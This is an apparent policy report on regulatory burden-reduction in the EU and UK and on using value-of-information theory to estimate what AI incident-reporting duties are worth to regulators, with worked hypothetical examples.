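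The Commission responded in the April paper with a revision of its Better Regulation rules, the internal rules on assessments, consultations and evaluations. It began applying the new approach immediately, before it had rewritten the guidelines that officials work from. The main changes for impact assessments are these:

- **Focus.** Officials draw up a "matrix of key impacts" at the start and analyse only the effects that matter most for the proposal. Costs and benefits remain part of the analysis, with figures "where available".
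- **Coverage.** More proposals should get an assessment, including "targeted" ones, which try to make an existing law work better or more cheaply without significantly changing its aims.
- **Scrutiny.** The Regulatory Scrutiny Board will see more assessments. It can still give a negative opinion on a major proposal, but for targeted ones it only recommends improvements.
- **Urgency.** The Commission will consider shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and "political context". Where feasible, an urgent proposal with significant effects still gets an assessment.
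- **Exceptions.** In extreme cases the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive the normal standards. Officials must then publish an analytical document, including a cost-benefit analysis, within three months of the proposal.

Under the new format, an assessment of a cut to reporting duties has to deal with the authority's loss of information only if officials list that loss as a key impact in the matrix. If they list only the savings for firms, they can produce a short, well-presented document that leaves the loss out. A proposal to trim reporting could easily count as targeted, and the Board could then ask for the missing analysis but could not give the assessment a negative opinion. That is weaker scrutiny than a major law receives, though stronger than Omnibus I received.

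The Commission also wants the Parliament and the Council to assess their own substantial amendments. Both promised in 2016 to do so where appropriate, but the Parliament has stopped and the Council never started. The Commission gives new reporting requirements for businesses as one example of a substantial amendment, and suggests the Standard Cost Model for estimating administrative costs. If this had applied to the AI Act, the legislators who added the chapter on general-purpose models would have had to estimate the cost of that chapter's reporting duties. The proposed template also has room for benefits, but the Commission offers no comparable method for calculating them.

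Other parts of the revision could remove paperwork without weakening oversight much. The Commission promises to apply the "once-only" principle, under which firms don't give the authorities the same data twice. Where appropriate, it also plans to use clauses that end a law on a set date, which would at least force somebody to decide whether a report is still useful. The paper announces a "deep cleaning" of existing law in 12 areas, including digital policy, during 2026 and 2027.

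The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied. She called "political context" too vague and noted that an analytical document could arrive too late to inform the debate if legislators finish within a few months. The complainants added that the commissioner who grants exceptions is also in charge of simplification, so he could be deciding on his own proposals.

Groups with different politics have criticised the revision. EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), from a federation of environmental groups, warns of "political shortcuts". EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026) is also critical, though it comes from a network of free-market think tanks that would normally welcome deregulation. A 2026 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, argues that the revision lowers the rules to match what the Commission already does. The European Economic and Social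 Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, backed simpler rules in September but asked for stronger evidence (EESC, *Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

The Commission told one group of critics that it would carry out more assessments and was now assessing two omnibus packages it would previously have exempted. The Good Lobby, in *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026), finds this unconvincing as long as the promise appears only in a letter. Bucher and Golberg, in *Better regulation in the EU needs a fresh start*, take a middle position, arguing that the system is robust but the institutions apply it weakly. Golberg used to direct this work at the Commission.

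### The UK's paperwork target

The UK measured the burden of its rules in 2005 at a little over £13 billion a year and set its own target of cutting it by 25%. By 2010 departments claimed to have saved £3.5 billion a year, slightly more than the target. Some of the changes were plainly sensible. For instance, companies could send documents to shareholders electronically, and clearer guidance and model forms saved small firms time without ending the underlying duty.

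The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending, surveyed businesses for its report *The Administrative Burdens Reduction Programme, 2008*. Only about 1% said that complying with regulation had become quicker in the previous year, and far more said it had become slower. The programme was still under way, so these results don't show its final effect.

The gap exists partly because the saving per business was small. The UK had about 4.5 million businesses in 2010, so £3.5 billion a year averages about £780 each. Firms could easily miss a saving of that size when it was spread over a year and many forms, especially if new rules arrived at the same time. Firms also told the auditors that they struggled to find out which rules applied to them and to keep up with changes, and shorter forms don't help much with that. Some of the savings may never have happened, because the model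 assumes full compliance and so counts savings from a shorter form even for firms that had never filled it in.

In later government surveys, the share of businesses that called regulation an obstacle to their success fell from about 60% in 2009 to about half in 2014. The surveys can't show how much of the decline was due to burden reduction, because the economy was recovering from a recession over the same years.

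### From paperwork to all business costs

The coalition government that took office in 2010 switched to offsetting and counted more kinds of cost. "One in, one out" began in 2011, followed by "one in, two out" in 2013 and "one in, three out" in 2016. Ministers now had to offset substantive compliance costs as well as paperwork, which removed the EU rule's bias against information obligations. The government said it had saved business £10 billion over the 2010 to 2015 parliament.

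A 2015 law then required every government to set a Business Impact Target for its term and report on it each year. The measure behind it is the equivalent annual net direct cost to business. Officials add up the costs that fall directly on businesses, usually over ten years, and subtract the benefits that go directly to businesses. They discount later years and then spread the total evenly:

**E = PV ÷ A**

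- E is the equivalent annual net direct cost to business.
- PV is the present value of the net direct costs over the whole period.
- A is the annuity factor, which converts a lump sum into equal yearly amounts. For ten years at the UK's discount rate of 3.5%, it is about 8.6.

If the incident-reporting duty from the invented example were a UK rule with the same figures in pounds, its recurring cost would be £600,000 a year. The one-off £1.5 million for setting up procedures would add £1.5 million ÷ 8.6, or about £174,000 a year, for a yearly total of about £774,000. For a permanent rule, the target counted five years of this total, about £3.9 million.

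The calculation counts only direct benefits to business. If an incident report led a regulator to recall a dangerous AI system, the injuries prevented would not be counted. If another AI company fixed its own model after hearing about the incident, its gain would probably be left out too, because it is indirect. A safety rule could therefore do a great deal of good and still have its full cost to business counted against the target.

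Departments had to estimate these wider effects elsewhere in the impact assessment, but the Regulatory Policy Committee could declare an assessment unfit only because of faults in the business cost figure or the analysis of effects on small firms. It graded the other sections, including the wider cost-benefit analysis and the monitoring plans, but even the lowest grade there did not make the assessment unfit. Departments short of time therefore had reason to prioritise the business cost figure and the small-firm analysis.

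From 2018, rules with a net effect on business below £5 million a year did not count towards the target and did not need the committee's approval. The invented duty would have fallen far below this threshold. A narrow AI reporting duty would therefore have faced no pressure from the target, but no independent reviewer would have asked what the reports were for.

### What the auditors found

The NAO's 2016 report *The Business Impact Target* pointed out that the target left out some of the most expensive decisions, such as the National Living Wage, a higher minimum wage for older workers. Businesses' costs could therefore rise while the government reported savings. Departments had also done little to check whether their predicted costs and benefits had come about, so ministers were mostly reporting forecasts.

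Many UK regulations require the department to review them after about five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee has repeatedly said that departments fail to produce many of these reviews. Without them, nobody can tell whether a reporting duty cost what officials expected, let alone whether it was useful.

The government also missed its own target. After the 2017 election it aimed to save business £9 billion, but by the end of that parliament in 2019 its own measure showed that costs had risen. Ministers introduced costly rules when they wanted to despite the target, but this doesn't show that small information obligations were equally safe. A register that only specialists use may have no minister to defend it against an offsetting rule, as a flagship policy would.

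Parliament abolished the target in 2023. Under the framework that replaced it, departments now send the committee an assessment of the options before ministers have chosen one. They then summarise the effects on society, business and households in a scorecard. This is an improvement for a reporting duty because the scorecard can include the harm it prevents, though someone still has to estimate that harm. The framework also raised the threshold for the committee's scrutiny to £10 million a year, so the committee will review even fewer reporting duties.

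In March 2025 the Labour government returned to a percentage target, promising to cut the administrative costs of regulation for business by 25% by the end of the parliament. That October it valued the cut at nearly £6 billion a year. Company reporting was among the first areas it chose, with plans to abolish the directors' report that companies prepare alongside their accounts. The report is a fair candidate because part of it repeats information available elsewhere. The pledge is narrower than the Business Impact Target and covers much the same costs as the 2005 programme.

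### Whether anyone measured the loss to oversight

None of the evaluations described here measured what an authority stopped noticing after a reporting duty ended. They include the NAO's 2008 and 2016 reports, the European Court of Auditors' 2018 report, the Centre for European Policy Studies' offsetting study, the Ombudsman's inquiry and the Commission's own account of its 2007 to 2012 programme. The Commission's environmental review came closest because officials asked what the reports were for, but they asked about duties still in force.

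This gap doesn't show that the cuts did harm. Much of the largest saving, on invoices, came without any loss of information, and some abolished reports probably had no readers. The evaluators were mostly examining whether burdens had fallen, as ministers had asked them to.

The loss is also hard to observe afterwards, because a regulator that no longer receives accident reports may never learn of a pattern they would have revealed. Before the duty ends, someone would have to record which decisions the regulator bases on the reports, and later check how it makes those decisions without them. Omnibus I offers a chance to do this, because companies just above the new size limits will keep reporting while similar companies just below them can stop.

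## Why the benefit side is usually left blank

The burden-reduction programmes counted costs because ministers had set targets for costs. In the EU, the UK and the US, officials who assess a new rule have instructions to estimate its benefits too, and to describe in words any they can't express in money. Yet for a reporting duty, the benefit entry is often a sentence or two with no figure.

### What official guidance requires

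In its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a handbook that predates the April 2026 revision, the European Commission says officials should consider "as many benefits and costs as possible, in a proportionate manner". Its list of benefits includes better information for markets and consumers. The Commission discusses information for regulators in a passage on cost savings, warning that abolishing a reporting duty can force an authority to carry out more inspections. Its examples are reports on hygiene and on banks' large exposures to particular clients. It calls these duties highly burdensome for businesses but "vital for public authorities".

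Under the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, officials should express a benefit in pounds if they can, in other numbers if they can't, and otherwise in words. The government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), which covers most new rules for business, applies the same order of preference to impact assessments.

In the US, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to include benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider" (quoted in GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, the more detailed federal guidance, in 2023, then withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Both versions require agencies to assess benefits.

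The figures with the most political weight leave out benefits. The Standard Cost Model and the EU's offsetting rule count only costs. The first Trump administration gave US agencies a budget for regulatory costs and told them to remove two rules for each new one. Shapiro points out in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that neither requirement took account of benefits.

A measure meant to include benefits can end up showing only costs. In 2025 the UK's Department for Business and Trade assessed a duty on employers to tell workers of their right to join a union. The department expected the duty to make society better off overall. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* (2025) reports that the department could not put a money value on the benefits, so it entered only employers' costs and arrived at a net value to society of minus £75.7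 million. Almost all of that figure is employers' direct costs of £8.7 million a year, which come to about £75 million over ten years after discounting.

A minister who reads only the summary figure sees a loss, even though the department expects a gain. A useless duty can also escape scrutiny when the benefit is left blank, because a department that writes "not monetised" may never have to explain who will use the information or how.

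### The benefit depends on a later decision

An incident report prevents harm only if an official reads it, recognises a fault and orders a remedy in time, and the provider then carries out the order. To value the report in advance, an assessor must estimate how likely each of these four steps is. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, all four happen about 24% of the time. At 50% each, they happen about 6% of the time. Two assessors who differ by this moderate amount on every step will therefore produce benefit estimates that differ about fourfold.

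The Commission has an extra difficulty because 27 member states enforce the rules it proposes. It tells officials that they often can't define enforcement activities in advance, since national governments decide on them later. An assessor valuing the AI Act's incident reports in 2021 could not have known how many people each national authority would assign to read them.

But firms' behaviour is uncertain too, and the Commission handles that with standard assumptions: full compliance, a "normally efficient" firm, and a default 25% on top of salaries for overheads. These assumptions are crude, but the Commission uses them anyway. It has no similarly crude assumption about a normally attentive regulator.

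UK departments already try to value information when they want public money to collect it. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) gives them evidence and methods for showing what a data project will achieve. The environment department's framework for "enabling benefits" (Defra, 2026) provides standard categories and rating criteria for benefits that are hard to price, such as better data and cyber security. Both are mainly for business cases, in which a department has to justify its own spending. When a department makes firms supply the data instead, the firms bear the cost, so the department presumably has less reason to value the information.

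Many other benefits depend on what people do later. A speed limit saves lives only if drivers slow down, but assessors can estimate the lives saved from decades of accident records. They have no record of how a new AI regulator responds to reports. The benefit is easier to estimate where the law specifies the response, as with the AI Act's seven-day deadline for authorities to act on a serious incident, than for the EU database, where the Act sets no deadline for anyone to act on a new entry.

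### The later decision gets the credit

Suppose an incident report leads an authority to recall a faulty AI system, and the recall prevents €5 million worth of injuries. The authority will probably credit the full €5 million to its recall power. Without the report, it might have learned of the fault from complaints some months later and prevented only €2 million worth. In that case, the report was worth €3 million, before subtracting the cost of producing and reading it.

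The recall power was just as necessary, because without it the report would have prevented nothing. The €5 million does not divide naturally between the report and the recall power, but an evaluator who credits all of it to the last step will conclude that every earlier step was worthless.

Officials can avoid this error by following the Commission's guidance and counting only the difference a provision makes compared with what would happen without it. Skipping this step matters little for a new law that creates both the report and the recall power, because the €5 million still appears in the law's total benefit. The error becomes serious when a simplification proposal would abolish the report and keep the recall power. Officials will then find the benefit listed under a provision they aren't changing, and may conclude that abolishing the report would lose nothing.

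### Known payers and scattered users

Officials know which firms will pay for a reporting duty and can ask them what it will cost. The people who benefit mostly don't know it, since nobody can identify the patient whom a faulty system would have injured next year. The Commission notes in its toolbox that costs often fall on a specific group, while benefits "tend to emerge over a longer period and may be more society-wide". A trade association will send in an estimate of its members' costs, but future accident victims have no association to estimate what they would gain.

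This affects what evidence officials receive, but it can't fully explain why the benefit side is left blank. Clean air benefits millions of people who never write to the government, and officials still value it by estimating the deaths avoided and multiplying by a standard value per life. The Commission cites OECD research that suggests about €3.5 million. Officials can do this because scientists have measured how pollution affects health, but nobody has measured how AI incident reports affect accidents.

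The direct users of confidential AI reports are also easy to find, since the laws name the authorities that receive them. An assessor who interviews firms about the hours they spend on compliance could also ask officials at those authorities which decisions they expect to make with the reports. The users of published safety frameworks are harder to identify, because anyone might read them.

### Rare and severe harms

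Frontier AI laws are partly meant to prevent disasters that have not yet happened. Assessors can put a monetary value on the harm from such a disaster, but its probability is harder to estimate. California's law covers risks that could kill more than 50 people, and at €3.5 million per life, 50 deaths come to €175 million. If incident reports lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, they would be worth €1.75 million a year, nearly three times the €600,000 cost of the hypothetical duty from earlier sections. If they lowered it by a tenth of a point, they would be worth only €175,000 a year. Officials have no record of past AI disasters to help them choose between these figures.

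The UK government tells officials to consider extreme risks in proportion to their importance, but warns that the usual statistical ranges "often do not adequately capture these risks". It also treats effects on national security as generally impossible to value in money. An official who follows this advice will describe the danger in words and leave it out of the monetary total.

Officials have good reason for this caution, because they could justify almost any reporting duty by assuming that it slightly reduces the probability of a large enough disaster, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong. Leaving the benefit out of the total avoids that abuse, but gives the same total as assuming that the reduction is zero.

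The rarity of accidents can't explain why benefit figures are missing for everyday systems such as software that sorts job applications. This software makes a very large number of decisions, and economists can estimate the wages a wrongly rejected applicant loses. For rarer accidents, the reports would gradually provide some of the missing data on how often they happen, especially if firms also reported near misses. An assessor who can't value a duty before it starts might therefore have a reasonable basis for doing so after five years.

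### Cheap duties get little analysis

Governments tell officials to match the effort they put into an assessment to the size of the rule's effects. This is sensible, since a £200,000 study of a £100,000 duty would waste money. The European Commission says of its techniques for valuing benefits that "it may not be worth applying these techniques for very small impacts". It treats costs the same way, letting officials skip the Standard Cost Model when the paperwork is insignificant.

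Officials know a rule's cost before they know its benefit, so they tend to judge its size by its cost. The UK government built this into its system. A department has to write a full impact assessment only if the net direct cost or saving to business exceeds £10 million a year. As a UK rule with the same figures in pounds, the invented incident-reporting duty would cost about £774,000 a year. That includes £600,000 for the reports and £174,000 for the one-off set-up costs, spread over ten years. The department would need only a proportionate estimate to show that the duty was under the limit, even if the reports prevented £100 million worth of injuries. A House of Lords committee recommends that departments publish estimated costs and benefits for these smaller rules as well, but the test does not require it.

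US federal agencies use a broader threshold. According to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to frequently asked questions, they must analyse a rule in depth if its benefits, costs or transfers reach $100 million in any one year. A low-cost rule with large benefits can therefore qualify, but only if someone first makes at least a rough estimate of those benefits. An agency with little time can avoid a lot of work by not making one.

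For small duties, proportionality is probably the most direct reason the benefit side is left blank, because nobody was asked to fill it in. But if it were the main reason in general, governments would have thoroughly studied the benefits of their expensive disclosure duties, and in American financial regulation they haven't always done so.

### The dispute over financial disclosure

In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to make public companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals". These are tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold that might come from mines controlled by armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to comply in the first year, but it did not quantify the benefits.

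Schwartz and Nelson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, traced each input in the SEC's cost estimate to its source. The SEC had combined two models submitted by outsiders. One came from the National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, and the other from a centre at Tulane University, where a first-year doctoral student had prepared it. Both models relied on unsupported assumptions or doubtful statistics for important inputs, and the SEC changed some of these inputs without good evidence. Journalists, scholars and judges then repeated the total as an official finding.

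The actual cost was probably much lower. Schwartz and Nelson report that far fewer companies filed than the SEC had expected, that many that did file made only perfunctory checks on their suppliers, and that early survey results also pointed to an overestimate. These findings do not establish the true cost. Perfunctory checks would also have reduced the benefit, since a company that barely questions its suppliers has little to tell its investors.

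Given what was at stake, money and time can't have been the main reason the benefit figure was missing. To calculate it, the SEC would have had to predict how companies would change their buying, how armed groups would respond, and how much violence this would prevent. Then it would have had to put a price on preventing rape. Schwartz and Nelson think this can't be done well, and conclude that governments should rethink their reliance on quantified analysis.

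Coates (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, had reached a similar view from six case studies, including bank capital requirements, British mortgage reforms and Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to report on their internal financial controls. For each rule, he used existing research to work out what a full quantified analysis would require and whether anyone could do it reliably. He found that the figures could only be "guesstimated", because the analysis depended on unreliable causal inferences, poor data, or economic and political models that experts dispute.

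Coates still thinks cost-benefit analysis is useful for organising a decision. He objects to the demand that regulators produce numbers and defend them before judges, which a federal appeals court made of the SEC in 2011. He expects this to encourage agencies to hide their judgements behind calculations. He limits his conclusions to finance, partly because financial markets keep changing and past relationships stop holding. AI systems also change quickly, so an incident rate from two years ago may be a poor guide to current models. However, only one of the six rules he examined was mainly a disclosure duty, and the difficulties of predicting a banking crisis do not necessarily apply to a notice about a faulty product.

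A larger survey gives some grounds for optimism. *The Analysis of Benefits in Consumer Protection Regulations* (Jackson and Rothstein, 2019) covers 72 recent US rules on consumer finance and similar problems. It sorts the benefits agencies claimed into 13 categories, such as correcting a lack of information or reducing consumers' mistakes, and scores how thoroughly the agencies analysed them. Practice varied by type of agency and legal setting. The paper presents 20 of the stronger analyses, covering ten kinds of benefit, as examples of the state of the art.

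Those differences suggest that how much a regulator writes about benefits depends on its staff, habits and legal duties, as well as on the difficulty of the subject. But the 20 examples were chosen as the best work, so they show what agencies can do rather than their usual practice. Many consumer disclosures also go to large numbers of similar people whose choices researchers can observe, whereas an AI incident report may go to a single office that acts on it once a year. Jackson and Rothstein list disclosure among the subjects that need more research.

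The usual defence of publishing only costs is that costs are solid and benefits are speculative. The conflict minerals case weakens that defence. The SEC published a poor cost estimate and no benefit estimate, and the public debate centred on the cost estimate. An agency could respond by publishing rough figures for both, with wide ranges. If it agrees with Coates that such figures are worthless, it could describe both in words. Neither approach supports publishing a net figure that contains only costs.

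### Whether valuing reports counts the same benefit twice

Many economists would object that a report has no benefit of its own to measure. Assessors already count the injuries that an AI safety law prevents as a benefit of that law, and reports are one way the authority makes sure firms obey it. If assessors also credit the reports with preventing those injuries, they count the same benefit twice. The European Commission warns officials against double-counting in general, and the UK government warns against double-counting costs that businesses pass on to households.

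The objection is right whenever the estimate for the safety rule assumes that everyone complies. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 injuries a year if every provider followed it. In practice it prevents 70 without incident reports and 85 with them, because the reports help the authority find providers that break the rule. The reports therefore prevent 15 injuries a year. But if an assessor has already credited the rule with 100, adding these 15 would give 115, which is more than even full compliance could prevent, instead of the correct total of 85.

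Reports can also have benefits that the safety rule's estimate doesn't include. One might reveal a danger that the rule's drafters didn't foresee, and lead to a new rule or a warning to other developers. Preventing injuries in this way is an additional benefit, provided nobody also credits it to the new rule. Reports can replace inspections, which saves the authority money. They can also show that a precaution is unnecessary, so that the government can drop it and save firms the expense.

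The strength of the objection therefore depends on the law. It is strongest for the AI Act's high-risk systems, which must meet detailed safety requirements as well as reporting duties. It is much weaker for California's SB 53, which sets no particular safety standard for the frameworks and reports that developers publish. Analysts assessing that law would have few other safety benefits to count twice, and they would find almost no benefit if they gave the disclosures no value.

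Officials who accept the objection when they adopt a law also have to apply it when they cut one. If the estimate that the safety rule prevents 85 injuries a year already includes the effect of the reports, abolishing the reports lowers that figure to 70. The Commission tells officials to check that cost savings do not reduce a law's benefits in this way. An assessment that counts the €600,000 saved on paperwork but leaves the 85 unchanged omits 15 extra injuries a year.

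## How to calculate what a report is worth

An assessor can value a report by estimating how much it will improve the authority's later decision. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*, meaning the expected gain from deciding after seeing the information instead of before. To calculate it, the assessor needs to know which actions the authority can take, the loss from each action in each possible situation, the probability of each situation, and how often the information will be wrong.

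### Why free information can't hurt

The theory began with the philosophical puzzle of why it is better to act on a probability based on more evidence, when one based on little evidence can be correct given that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several early answers. In a two-page note found in his archive in 1986, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved that it is better to act on more evidence. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published her own argument in 1931. One of her examples is a photographer who can only take his pictures in fine weather and has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. A forecast would be worth something to him because he could stay at home if it predicted rain.

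The best-known proof is in a three-page note by the statistician I. J. Good from 1967. Someone who has to choose before an experiment picks one action and keeps to it whatever the experiment would have shown. Someone who sees the result first can pick the best action for each result, and is still free to pick the same one every time. In symbols:

**Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)**

- f(j, k) is the expected payoff of action j if the experiment gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result.
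- maxⱼ means taking the highest figure over all the actions.
- Σₖ means adding up over all the results.

The left side is the expected payoff from seeing the result before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff from choosing without it. They are equal only if one action is best whatever the result. Free information therefore never has negative value for a single decision-maker who can ignore it, and it has zero value if no possible result would change the decision. A report that confirms a decision can still have been worth having, provided it might have changed that decision.

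Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000) developed ways to apply this reasoning to practical sampling problems. Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966) expressed the value of information as the most that the decision-maker should pay for it.

### What perfect information would be worth

We can now calculate the benefit of the hypothetical incident-reporting duty and compare it with the duty's cost. Suppose that once a year the regulator must decide whether to order a fix for a class of AI systems that may contain a dangerous defect. The fix costs €20 million and removes the danger. The chance of a defect is 5%, and an unfixed defect causes €200 million of harm.

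| Regulator's choice | Loss if there is a defect (5%) | Loss if there is none (95%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the fix | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Leave the systems alone | €200 million | €0 | €10 million |

Without reports, the regulator leaves the systems alone and expects to lose €10 million. If it knew for certain whether the defect was there, it would order the fix only in the 5% of cases that need it, and its expected loss would be 5% × €20 million, or €1 million. Perfect information is therefore worth €9 million. The general formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is:

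**EVPI = minₐ Σ p(θ) L(a, θ) − Σ p(θ) minₐ L(a, θ)**

- a is an action, such as ordering the fix.
- θ (theta) is a possible state of affairs, such as the presence of a defect.
- p(θ) is the probability of that state.
- L(a, θ) is the loss from taking action a when the state is θ.
- minₐ means taking the lowest figure over all the actions, and Σ means adding up over all the states.

The first term is the €10 million and the second is the €1 million, so a perfect report would be worth €9 million. No report is perfect, so that is the most any reporting duty could be worth for this decision. An assessor can calculate this ceiling without knowing how accurate the reports will be. If it were below the €600,000 a year that providers spend on filing, the duty could not pay for itself through this decision and the assessor could stop there.

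A regulator can use a refinement from health economics to help decide what to ask. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of *partial* perfect information as the most that further research on one uncertain input could be worth. Suppose the regulator is also unsure of the cost of the fix, which could be anywhere from €12 million to €28 million. Learning only the exact cost would be worth nothing, because even the cheapest fix costs more than the €10 million the regulator expects to lose by doing nothing. A form that asked providers to estimate repair costs but not to describe the fault would therefore collect the wrong information.

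### What real reports would be worth

Suppose the year's reports together raise an alarm 60% of the time when there is a defect, and 5% of the time when there isn't. The regulator first has to work out how often it will see an alarm:

- A real defect raises an alarm in 5% × 60% = 3% of cases.
- A false alarm occurs in 95% × 5% = 4.75% of cases.
- The regulator therefore sees an alarm in 7.75% of cases.

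After an alarm, the chance of a defect is 3% ÷ 7.75%, or about 39%. With no alarm, it is 2% (the cases in which the reports miss a defect) ÷ 92.25% (all cases with no alarm), or about 2.2%.

| What the reports show | How often | Chance of a defect | Expected loss from ordering the fix | Expected loss from leaving the systems alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7.75% | 39% | €20 million | €77 million |
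| No alarm | 92.25% | 2.2% | €20 million | €4.3 million |

The regulator orders the fix after an alarm and otherwise does nothing. It expects to spend 7.75% × €20 million = €1.55 million on fixes and to lose 2% × €200 million = €4 million to the defects that the reports miss. The total is €5.55 million, so the reports are worth €10 million − €5.55 million = €4.45 million a year. The formula for the expected value of imperfect information (EVII) follows the same steps:

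**EVII = minₐ Σ p(θ) L(a, θ) − Σₓ p(x) minₐ Σ p(θ | x) L(a, θ)**

- x is a possible finding, here an alarm or no alarm, and Σₓ means adding up over the findings.
- p(x) is the probability of that finding.
- p(θ | x) is the probability of state θ once the regulator has seen x.

For a choice between acting and doing nothing, where the regulator would otherwise do nothing, this reduces to a sum that fits on the back of an envelope:

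**V = p × d × (H − K) − (1 − p) × f × K**

- V is the value of the reports, or zero if the sum is negative.
- p is the chance of a defect, H the harm it does, and K the cost of the fix.
- d is the share of defects that the reports detect, and f is the false-alarm rate.

The first part is the harm the regulator avoids by fixing real defects, less the cost of fixing them (€5.4 million). The second is what it wastes on needless fixes (€0.95 million).

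Filing the reports would cost €600,000, and the regulator would spend another €240,000 reading them. Subtracting both from the €4.45 million leaves a net benefit of about €3.6 million. The benefit would still exceed the cost if the safety staff's time were worth three times their pay. The example shows how a duty can be worth more than it costs even when it appears only as a burden in the Standard Cost Model. Because the inputs are made up, it doesn't show that a real AI reporting duty is worth its cost.

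It can also be a bad one. Suppose that when there is no defect, the regulator still gets a false alarm 50% of the time. The regulator then sees an alarm in 3% + 47.5% = 50.5% of cases, and when it does, the chance of a defect is only 5.9%. Leaving the systems alone would cost an expected €11.9 million, less than the €20 million fix. A sensible regulator would therefore ignore the alarm, so the reports are worth nothing, yet providers spend €600,000 a year producing them. With these figures, the reports lose all their value once the false-alarm rate passes about 28%. A law that makes firms report every minor malfunction could easily push the rate above that.

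The result also depends on what the regulator would learn anyway. If complaints, journalists and voluntary disclosures already flagged 40% of defects with the same 5% rate of false alarms, those sources would be worth €2.65 million. A duty that raised detection to 60% would add only €1.8 million. Subtracting the value of existing sources from the benefits is like subtracting business-as-usual costs, which firms would incur without the duty, from the costs.

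### Which details a report needs

Shortening a report can't make it more informative. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) makes this idea precise. It defines one experiment as more informative than another if, for any decision, every pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. It proves that this holds whenever someone with the first result could reproduce the second from it by leaving things out or adding random noise. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that when there are only two possible states, such as defective or sound, the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, missed defects and false alarms.

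Suppose a ministry could save €180,000 a year by dropping the explanation of the cause from every incident report. If officials rely on that explanation to dismiss harmless incidents, the false alarm rate might rise from 5% to 15%. The reports would then be worth €2.55 million a year instead of €4.45 million, a loss of €1.9 million. If officials never use the explanation, the error rates stay the same and the ministry saves the €180,000 without making the reports less valuable.

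Other changes to a form involve a trade-off. Suppose a broader definition of an incident lets the regulator catch 80% of defects but raises false alarms to 20%. Which definition is worth more depends on the size of the harm. With harm of €200 million, the broader definition is worth €3.4 million, less than the original. With harm of €350 million, the broader definition is worth €9.4 million and the original €8.95 million. More false alarms can therefore be justified when a duty is aimed at worse accidents.

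A report's worth also depends on timing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares reporting frameworks and finds that they differ on how much detail about causes a first report should include. The European Commission asks for a likely cause and leaves the definitive one to the final report. The frameworks of the OECD and of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are designed to record causes in detail from the start. The paper suggests that some fields, such as the number of users harmed, might be optional at first because a firm may not know the answer yet. On the value-of-information view, an early guess is worth requiring only if the authority might act on it before the final report arrives.

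### When the decision can wait

In the calculation so far, the regulator decides once and for all. Often it can wait until it knows more, and being able to wait has a value of its own. Environmental economists call this *quasi-option value*, a term from 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. Farming is irreversible, but preserving the forest this year leaves both choices open next year, when scientists may know more about what lives there. The quasi-option value is the expected benefit of waiting minus the expected benefit of making the better choice now. Waiting has no advantage if nobody would learn anything in the meantime.

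To apply this to the example, suppose the chance of a defect is 12%, and the €200 million of harm falls evenly over ten years. The regulator can't recover the €20 million once providers have spent it. Ignoring discounting, its choices are these:

- Leaving the systems alone for good costs an expected 12% × €200 million = €24 million.
- Ordering the fix now costs €20 million.
- Waiting a year for the reports costs €2.4 million in harm during that year, €2.32 million for fixes after alarms, and €8.64 million in later harm from defects the reports miss. The total is €13.36 million.

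An assessor who compared only the first two would recommend the fix. Waiting is better by €6.64 million, but only because of the reports. Without them, the regulator would know no more after a year and would order the same fix, but €2.4 million of expected harm would have occurred in the meantime. A reporting duty can therefore make a lighter approach to regulation defensible. A government that declines to impose strict rules on AI because the risks are still unclear needs reports more than one that already has strict rules.

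A system generates incident reports only if people are using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people can learn about in two ways. Scaling it up is informative but risks irreversible harm, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on the technology's growth in each period, adjusted as the regulator learns more, gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm privately knows. The regulator sets each cap from its own information, so reports that add to that information can raise the worst-case result and can't lower it.

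Option value is easy to exaggerate. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that in a choice between full development and none, option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. An assessor who adds the two together for the same decision counts part of the benefit twice. The OECD found few attempts to measure option value. A study of Costa Rican forests concluded that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. But in a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, the chance to learn for a year before committing was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvements.

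### When several authorities use one report

A firm writes a report once, but any number of officials can read it. If five national authorities each faced the regulator's decision in their own market, with the same figures, one set of reports would be worth 5 × €4.45 million = €22.25 million. Filing would still cost €600,000, although reading would cost five times as much.

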